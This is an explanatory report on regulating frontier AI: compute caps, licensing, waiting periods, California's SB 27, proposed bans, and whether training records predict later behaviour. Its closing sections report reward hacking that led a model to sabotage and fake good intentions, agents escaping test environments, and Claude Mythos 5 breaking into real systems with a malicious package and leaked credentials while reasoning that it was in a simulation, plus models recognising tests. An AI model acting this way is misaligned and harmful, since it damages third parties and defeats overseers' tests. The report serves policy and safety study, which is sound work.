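Once auditors can verify how a company uses its compute, a government could limit how much goes to capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would do this indirectly by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models.

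The November version sets a direct cap instead. In a summary on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put more durable rules in place. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the California bill would write a research cap into law.

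The length of the delay is hard to estimate because it depends on how much AI progress needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons (the length of the tasks that AI can complete). But the model assumes that AI cannot set off an explosion of progress by improving software alone, and the risk of such an explosion is one of the main reasons for wanting a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that a compute shortage may slow researchers down because they need compute to test new algorithms, but suggests that caps alone are unlikely to slow them dramatically. A one-year delay is possible, but the evidence does not support such a precise figure.

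Lifland prefers a cap to a rule that only delays training runs. If researchers kept improving their methods during a delay, the improvements would accumulate and the next permitted run might produce a sudden jump in ability. Someone might also steal the methods before they were used. A cap on all capabilities research would slow the experiments as well as the final run.

A constant cap has a different flaw, which the AI Futures Project itself identified in August. It provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help with safety research. The think tank IFP would instead have companies shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research passed specified risk thresholds. This would avoid a slowdown before one was needed, but someone would have to measure the risk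 correctly and in time, which is much harder than measuring compute shares.

Safety research may also need more compute without capabilities research having to be cut. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking the extra compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research.

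Gan's result is a problem for Dean and Larsen, whose example more than doubles the share of compute that serves customers. But the regulator in Gan's model sets a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out long delays from the start. The model also assumes that more safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger. If safety research depended more on time than on compute, the case for a cap would be stronger than it appears from these figures.

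The most common political objection is that American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would not. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It adds that a slowdown would also hold China back, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is having nine times as much AI compute as China. A cap would preserve this advantage because it changes how companies use their chips, not how many they own. If China came too close, the United States could return those chips to research. This argument depends on American export controls continuing to limit how many chips China can buy.

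## The case for permission, waiting periods or a ban

Reports, audits and compute accounts provide more information about what an AI company is doing, but none of them makes the company stop. Some researchers and lawmakers think safety information matters only if it can be used to stop a risky step, so they want companies to wait for evidence of safety before taking each one.

A licensing system lets a company go ahead once a regulator approves. A waiting period holds back every new model for a fixed time, however well it does in tests. A ban rules out some models until people know how to build them safely.

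### Licences to release and develop models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control.

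Their plan had three parts. Experts would set safety standards, companies would register and report so that regulators could see what they were developing, and some authority would make companies meet the standards. They doubted that voluntary certification would be enough to ensure compliance. Alternatives included an agency with power to punish violations and licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI".

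A licence for development could stop a model before training began, whereas a licence for deployment alone would be another product test. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so Anderljung and colleagues proposed to cover any model that *could* have dangerous abilities, and to use training compute as a first way to identify such models. They also suggested that future standards might require a risk assessment before training and forbid large jumps in ability between generations. Smaller jumps would make evidence about one model more useful for judging the next. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

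In November 2026, Amodei asked for a power of this kind, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Unlike a licence requirement, this would let a company proceed unless the government objected.

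### How drug regulators control development

Many people who want AI licences point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison. They call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow it.

Drug regulators get involved long before there is anything to sell. Any drug under study in the United States must first be approved as an "Investigational New Drug". The company tests it on animals, then on healthy people to see whether it is toxic, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The regulator learns the results at about the same time as the company, though in less detail. The company then submits a massive file of evidence, and the regulator decides whether the company may sell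 the drug. After approval, the regulator can still demand more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A drug company follows the agency's testing rules because it needs approval. The agency needs good data to decide, so it checks that the company has followed them. It probably wants stronger evidence than the company would gather on its own, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to behave well over many years, because newer drugs earn more than older ones and every new drug needs approval. AI companies depend on a stream of new models, so they might respond in the same way.

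### Why AI fits this system badly

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would not suit frontier AI. One reason is that the regulator needs an identifiable thing to approve. In medicine this is usually a molecule, which stays the same from the first trial to sale. An AI licence might cover one checkpoint, a family of models or a whole system, and a company could alter any of these the day after approval.

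Another reason is that nobody knows the odds of harm from frontier AI. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the ways a drug can fail. They have long experience of liver damage, for instance, with established measurements and statistics, and trials can include enough patients to detect side effects. With frontier AI, experts may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. A regulator can ask for more tests but has no obvious way to decide how many are enough.

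A model may also harm people who have never used it, for example by breaking into computer systems, whereas an unsafe heart drug mainly harms the patients who take it. Some medical products can harm other people too, by spreading infection, but specialists know many of the warning signs. Finally, different organisations may train, adapt and deploy a model, so there may be no single company whose conduct the regulator can control.

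Other conditions are easier to meet. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with few companies, and only a handful can afford to train frontier models. Drug regulators also need to know when a company is developing or testing a drug. Compute accounting could provide some of this information for AI. The main obstacle is judging what the tests mean. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods, and experience with lighter rules, to reduce some of these difficulties over time.

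### Waiting periods

A waiting period needs much less judgement. Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could later make the wait much longer. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

The proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Companies have long used models for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, and the successor could build another, with no human taking part or understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it. He calls the wait "a control rod" for the process, like the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

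Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor might enforce such a rule. For each checkpoint, the developer computes a "hash", a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with the auditor. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so the auditor can later confirm which version staff are using without holding a copy of it. Staff may test the checkpoint straight away but may not use it for anything else until the wait is over. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults in more capable models, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, take longer to find.

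Suppose the wait is 10 days and a company files a checkpoint on 1 March. Staff can start working with it on 11 March. If the company files another on 2 March, staff can switch to that one on 12 March. If it files every day, the rule keeps staff 10 days behind the newest model without stopping progress.

Wang's proposed rule would let the company continue training during the wait. If the rule blocked the next stage of training, companies would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

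Repairing a model restarts the waiting period, because the repaired version has a new fingerprint. This ensures the company has time to test the repair, but a company that finds a minor fault on day 55 of a 60-day wait may prefer to leave it unrepaired.

The right length is uncertain. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that, under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's 14 days include only 10 business days, while 60 days include about 43.

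### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026. It would impose a waiting period and a cap on research compute from 1 April 2027. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. The waiting period runs from the last change to the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, test it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves the length of the waiting period blank.

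Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but see several weaknesses in it. The most serious is that models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt from both limits. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below the threshold may already be better at research than a larger model that is several months old. A company could therefore do its research with small new models and never wait. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that a startup could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research without waiting, and that the results might get back to the frontier company.

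Enforcement would also start slowly. Companies would have to publish regular reports on their models' abilities and compute use, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect. The regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. Fines for each violation could reach $1 million or a share of global revenue per day, whichever is greater, but the bill does not yet specify the share, and only the attorney general could seek the fines. A companion bill, AB 1, would require embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. If both bills passed, those evaluators might notice a violation much sooner.

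Attorney General Rob Bonta and the California Department of Justice are among the bill's sponsors, and some OpenAI employees have welcomed it. Mowshowitz endorses it but says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have worried more about poor implementation. The bill might conflict with a future federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's bills appeared.

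### How much delay a wait would cause

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

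A simplified example shows why the total delay can still be longer than the wait. Suppose a new model lets staff work twice as fast as the old one, and building the next model would take 100 days at the old speed. Without a wait, staff use the new model from the start and finish in 50 days. With a 60-day wait, they do 60% of the work at the old speed and the remaining 40% at double speed, which takes another 20 days. They finish in 80 days, 30 days later than they would have without the wait. If the same thing happened with four models in a row, the total delay would be 120 days.

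Lifland reports similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

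Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so these agreements are not independent evidence. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. He says his figures are very uncertain.

The AI Futures Model is an attempt to predict when AI will be able to take over AI research, and how fast progress will be after that. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more progress AI needed before a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in this method, since nobody knows what time horizon AI would have at that point. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the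 gain is 0.5. They estimate how long that gain takes to double, then project it forward. After two doublings the gain would be 2, and engineers would work three times as fast as they would without AI.

The forecasts also depend heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and judge what their results mean. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a result will have real value outside the experiment. Both versions assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress. At the original rate of improvement in judgement, AI would surpass top experts at nearly all intellectual work in June 2027. At the slower rate, this would happen in February 2029. The difference is 20 months, about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

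A waiting period delays progress more if AI is speeding up research a lot, and hardly at all if it isn't. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a rule that would barely slow progress if they were right. The estimate of 126 days is much less reliable than this general relationship. Even if it is correct, it is only about a third of a year, and Amodei has argued for pacing because "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A longer waiting period might bring the delay closer to that. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

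### Releasing a model before it builds its successor

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a condition to Amodei's proposal. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. During that waiting period, customers and outside researchers could find faults that the company's own tests had missed.

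Release carries its own risks, because users may get around the safeguards. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) summarises Patel as answering that letting a model help improve itself is riskier than letting the public use it, so a company that does not trust a model enough to release it should not use it for self-improvement either. The reasoning is persuasive for general misbehaviour but less so for specialised dangers. A model that is very good at finding software flaws, for instance, might be more dangerous in the hands of criminals than in a closely monitored laboratory. Release would also let foreign competitors distil the model sooner.

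Rules that delay only the release would have the opposite flaw. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing release without also postponing development and internal use. Its examples include Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos from the public and the export controls on Fable. Such a delay may protect the public from the current model while the company uses it to build a stronger one.

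### The case for a ban

Waiting periods and licences both assume that people will find problems in time to correct them. Supporters of a ban think the most important failure may leave nobody able to correct it. CFG therefore proposes that governments decide in advance which systems are "too risky to be developed in the first place", possibly including agents that make long-term plans. Companies would also have to guarantee safety before starting development. CFG points out that a dangerous model can escape even if its developer decides not to release it, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Researchers sometimes build dangerous models on purpose to study them, so a strict ban on development could stop some safety research.

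The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. They think humanity could probably survive many disasters that AI might cause, including wars, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but that a superintelligence pursuing its own goals might permanently take away people's ability to correct it. They expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems powerful enough to do this, so developers could not safely practise solving them beforehand. They add that developers have failed to solve much easier problems, such as jailbreaks and reward hacking.

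The argument depends on the claim that the worst problems will appear only when it is too late. The incidents of 2026 give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that smaller failures will come first. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped their test environments that summer, and according to Parrack the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. The damage was recoverable, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards. But people could still detect and shut down these models, so the incidents are weak evidence about a model capable enough to prevent detection and shutdown.

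Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI would be unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. They do not think anyone has to prove that catastrophe is likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are opinions, and no one has a reliable way to check them.

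Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict by current standards, since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used 38 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would prohibit research towards superintelligence, because better methods could let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

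To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval fairly quickly, but would need years to train a banned one.

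The plan's proponents acknowledge that it would have serious drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI systems, industry and investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The halt might last decades. The proponents also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Some lawmakers want a halt much sooner. Mowshowitz mentions another new California bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time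 to negotiate with China. They disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference, while Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary.

### Whether China would take the lead

If American companies had to wait and Chinese companies did not, the country that cared less about safety might build the most powerful AI. This risk depends on how far ahead the United States is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. The AI Futures Project has since estimated that it would take about a year.

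By these figures, a 60-day waiting period would be tolerable but would significantly reduce the American lead over China. The modelled delay of 126 days is about a third of the year China would need to catch up during a complete halt. If China's progress did not slow at all, the same delay would use up roughly half to all of the current American lead of four to eight months.

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to develop AI more slowly. Careful development may make up for some of the delay by preventing accidents that cause delays of their own. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A slower pace would also give American companies time to improve their security, and a lead is worth little if another country can steal the model.

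His main argument rests on the ninefold American advantage in compute. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, he estimates that the company could do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. It could therefore use part of its lead for safety and still catch up later. The advantage would also help in areas other than research. If China devoted half its compute to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

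This is a good reply to the objection against waiting periods and caps, as long as export controls hold. It does not justify a long halt by the United States alone, because the kind of pacing Parrack describes lets companies continue research at a lower speed. Supporters of a ban accept this, which is why Scher and colleagues want China to help lead the agreement. They estimate that even a deal between the two countries would last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. As a small start on cooperation, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.

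### Whether large companies would gain

Critics also fear that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition. A company with billions in revenue can pay for months of tests and a team of lawyers, but a new competitor may not be able to. This suspicion is reasonable, because staff of large AI companies helped write the early case for licensing. The comparison with drugs also supports it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval is the experiments a company must run beforehand, and that the system may depend on an industry with few companies. A regulator might therefore find it easier to work with a market of few companies, which is what critics want to prevent.

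The objection applies much less to SB 27. A company that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research would not have to wait, so the rule would slow the leaders and give smaller competitors a chance to catch up. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The drawback is that a small company could develop something dangerous without waiting, although the amount of compute it would need makes this less likely.

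### Giving permission when nobody can verify safety

Korzekwa's premise that nobody can reliably evaluate an advanced AI is a problem for licensing as well as for product testing, because a regulator who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one has no good basis for granting or refusing a license. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable given the current science. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

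The AI Futures Project has suggested replacing a verdict of "safe" with a maximum level of risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at an average of 1% a month. A company could therefore receive permission to run a far higher risk than American aviation rules allow, which is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. The group chose such a high limit because it assumed that the risk at full speed would be 75%, and that a stricter American limit might let China take the lead.

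The estimates would also be open to pressure. Companies would try to persuade assessors that their models were harmless, and a government could use an unfavourable assessment to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because the assessments would rest on judgement. A waiting period is harder to manipulate because an auditor only has to compare two dates and check how staff used the model.

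But a waiting period can end without showing that the model is safe. Suppose a model tries to deceive its testers on day 30 of a 60-day wait. If the law requires only the wait, the company can still deploy the model on day 61. To prevent this, someone must have the power to extend the wait or block the model, and that person faces the same difficult judgement as a licensing agency.

Much then depends on whether the government must show that a model is dangerous or the company must show that it is safe. Amodei's plan lets the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so a model with uncertain risks would probably go ahead. CFG's plan would stop that model, because the company must guarantee safety before it begins. If no company could give that guarantee, a licensing system would become a ban. Howard feared SB 1047 would have this effect on open models.

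A ban only postpones this judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Scientists would have to reach that consensus largely by studying weaker systems, and someone would have to decide when they had reached it.

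## Does evidence from training predict how a model will behave?

A regulator who could read every training log and test every checkpoint would gain little unless this evidence helped predict what the model would do later. Korzekwa's first premise, that nobody can reliably judge a finished model by testing it, gives reason to doubt that it would. If the premise is true, tests of an unfinished model should be even less useful, since the model will change again before anyone uses it.

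The objection is strong against tests, but development also produces evidence that does not come from testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A tester watching it play would have seen it reach the coin every time. Someone who read the training set-up would have noticed that the coin never moved, and would have known to move it.

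Besides testing checkpoints, a regulator could use records of what happened during training and forecasts based on a model's compute. Each can mislead, but for different reasons.

### Forecasts from scale

The most successful forecasts in AI concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and it roughly follows the formula

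L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training compute and L is the loss. Developers choose a, b and c to fit the results of small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove.

Suppose models trained with 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP have losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.4, and the second lowered it by 0.2, half as much. If the pattern continues, a third should lower it by 0.1, to 1.1 for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

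OpenAI reported in 2023 that, shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it had used this method to predict the model's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate. According to AICatNews' *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a summary of OpenAI's own account, the company also correctly predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of Python programming problems. But the approach failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Among the smaller models, performance got worse as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

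*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common such surprises are, using results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to be useful or showed no trend. The sudden jumps matter most for safety, because if every small model fails a hacking test, their scores don't show whether the next model will pass.

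The trends also sometimes differed between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found different patterns in three of them. On a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, although both groups had trained models on some of the same data. However, the models in the second study had at most 1 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

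Researchers have made some progress since. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a simple formula to predict performance from training compute and the amount of text the model receives with each task. Its tests used versions of Llama 2, an older and fairly small model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to post-training as one cause, because it often brings out abilities already latent in the base model. Two models trained with similar amounts of compute can therefore perform very differently. A forecast made before training would have to allow for post-training methods that the company might not have chosen yet.

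Forecasts based on scale can indicate that a planned model will probably be more capable overall than the last one. That is enough for Belfield, who uses compute thresholds only to decide which models deserve scrutiny before anyone knows what they can do. The forecasts are much weaker evidence about any particular dangerous ability, and a model's loss provides no evidence about whether the model will deceive people or ignore instructions.

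### Cheating in training and what follows it

Training records can show how a model earned its rewards, which may be impossible to tell from the finished model. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described an experiment on what happens when a model earns rewards by cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

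The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project about detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned about faking good intentions in half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A tester who only chatted with the final model would have found little wrong, but the training record would still have shown the cheating.

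In 2026 Anthropic ran a larger version of the experiment. The company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 sets of tasks that the company knew were open to cheating, then put the variant and eight ordinary Anthropic models through a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. Before the extra training, the same model had not made unauthorised attacks in any of the researchers' simulations. Yet the variant seemed well behaved when there was no grader to satisfy, and one of the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong.

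This is the best evidence that development can reveal something tests of a finished model miss. The researchers compared one model before and after one change, so the cheating very likely caused the attacks. But they had deliberately filled the training with flawed tasks, which most companies try to remove. Nobody yet knows how much cheating in an ordinary training run should cause alarm.

The same training can also affect two models differently. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two open models on examples of cheating and then tested them on 13 new kinds of exploit. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one cheated in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. Someone who knew only that a model had learned to cheat could have predicted fairly well how capable it was of cheating, but not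 how often it would cheat without being told to.

Developers also need to respond carefully to what they find. Vaid notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) that training a model against a warning signal can remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

### The signs before Claude Mythos 5's attack

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence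 that it was not. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once testers knew what the fault looked like, they could measure it easily. When Anthropic built a test with these features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates may be too high, but the difference between the models is large.

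The company then searched its training records for earlier signs. It found many mild cases, such as a model deciding that it could break a rule because the grader would not check. It also wrote 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke severe biased reasoning, and scored each model on them from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic's figures for three models, some of them approximate, show how poorly the mild cases matched the severe ones:

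| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Average score midway through training | Average score at or near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Mythos 5 had the fewest mild cases late in training but by far the worst score. The rates are hard to compare because the models trained on different mixes of tasks. In certain computer and website tasks, models also sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying the environment was simulated, but this narrower sign was no clearer. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in 0.14% of episodes and the safer Opus 5 in 0.21%.

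The midway scores were more informative. Mythos 5 already did much worse than the other two, so testing a checkpoint could have given a warning if anyone had thought to do it. But a very early test could have caused a false alarm, because Opus 5 scored 4.4 early in its training, slightly worse than the finished Mythos 5, and improved to 1.9 by the midpoint. Three models are too few to show how often a checkpoint predicts the final result, and Anthropic designed the scenarios after the attack, when it knew which fault to look for.

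Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice between them turned out to matter a great deal. Only the first version practised on tasks that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task was impossible instead of looking for a way around an obstacle. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version.

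Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left these tasks out. In a later experiment, engineers continued training the midway checkpoint, which had scored 5.2, with a wider set of the tasks. The resulting model scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen. The decision to leave the tasks out was therefore a better warning than the test results, but only to someone who knew what the tasks did. At the time, Anthropic had little evidence that they would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

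An outside inspector would have faced the same problem. Training records are most useful for warning of habits that a company has accidentally rewarded, such as cheating or arguing around a rule. They become more useful as researchers learn which habits lead to worse ones, but they are little help in predicting how far a model will go in a situation nobody has anticipated.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

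Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, seems to begin early in training, so testing models earlier may not avoid it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability inside six openly available models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, telling it in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity for both prompts, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences across the pairs. The result was a direction, in the mathematical space that describes the model's activity, along which evaluation and real use should separate.

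They then checked whether new prompts, taken from real conversations and a test of honesty, separated along it. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Each of the six models scored above 0.7 in at least one layer, which is better than chance but far from perfect. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style, so the measurement may partly reflect style rather than recognition of a test.

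The models rarely said that they might be in a test. A second AI model, acting as a grader, found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The model usually didn't mention a test even on the prompts that looked most like tests judging by its internal activity. Testers who rely on a model to say when it suspects a test may therefore miss many cases.

Heidari and colleagues also examined earlier stages of training for two of the models. The base models already distinguished tests from real use to some extent. The first stage of post-training made the distinction clearer, and later stages changed it little. An inspector who tested a checkpoint from the middle of post-training would therefore face much the same problem as one who tested the finished model.

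More capable models show more openly that they recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

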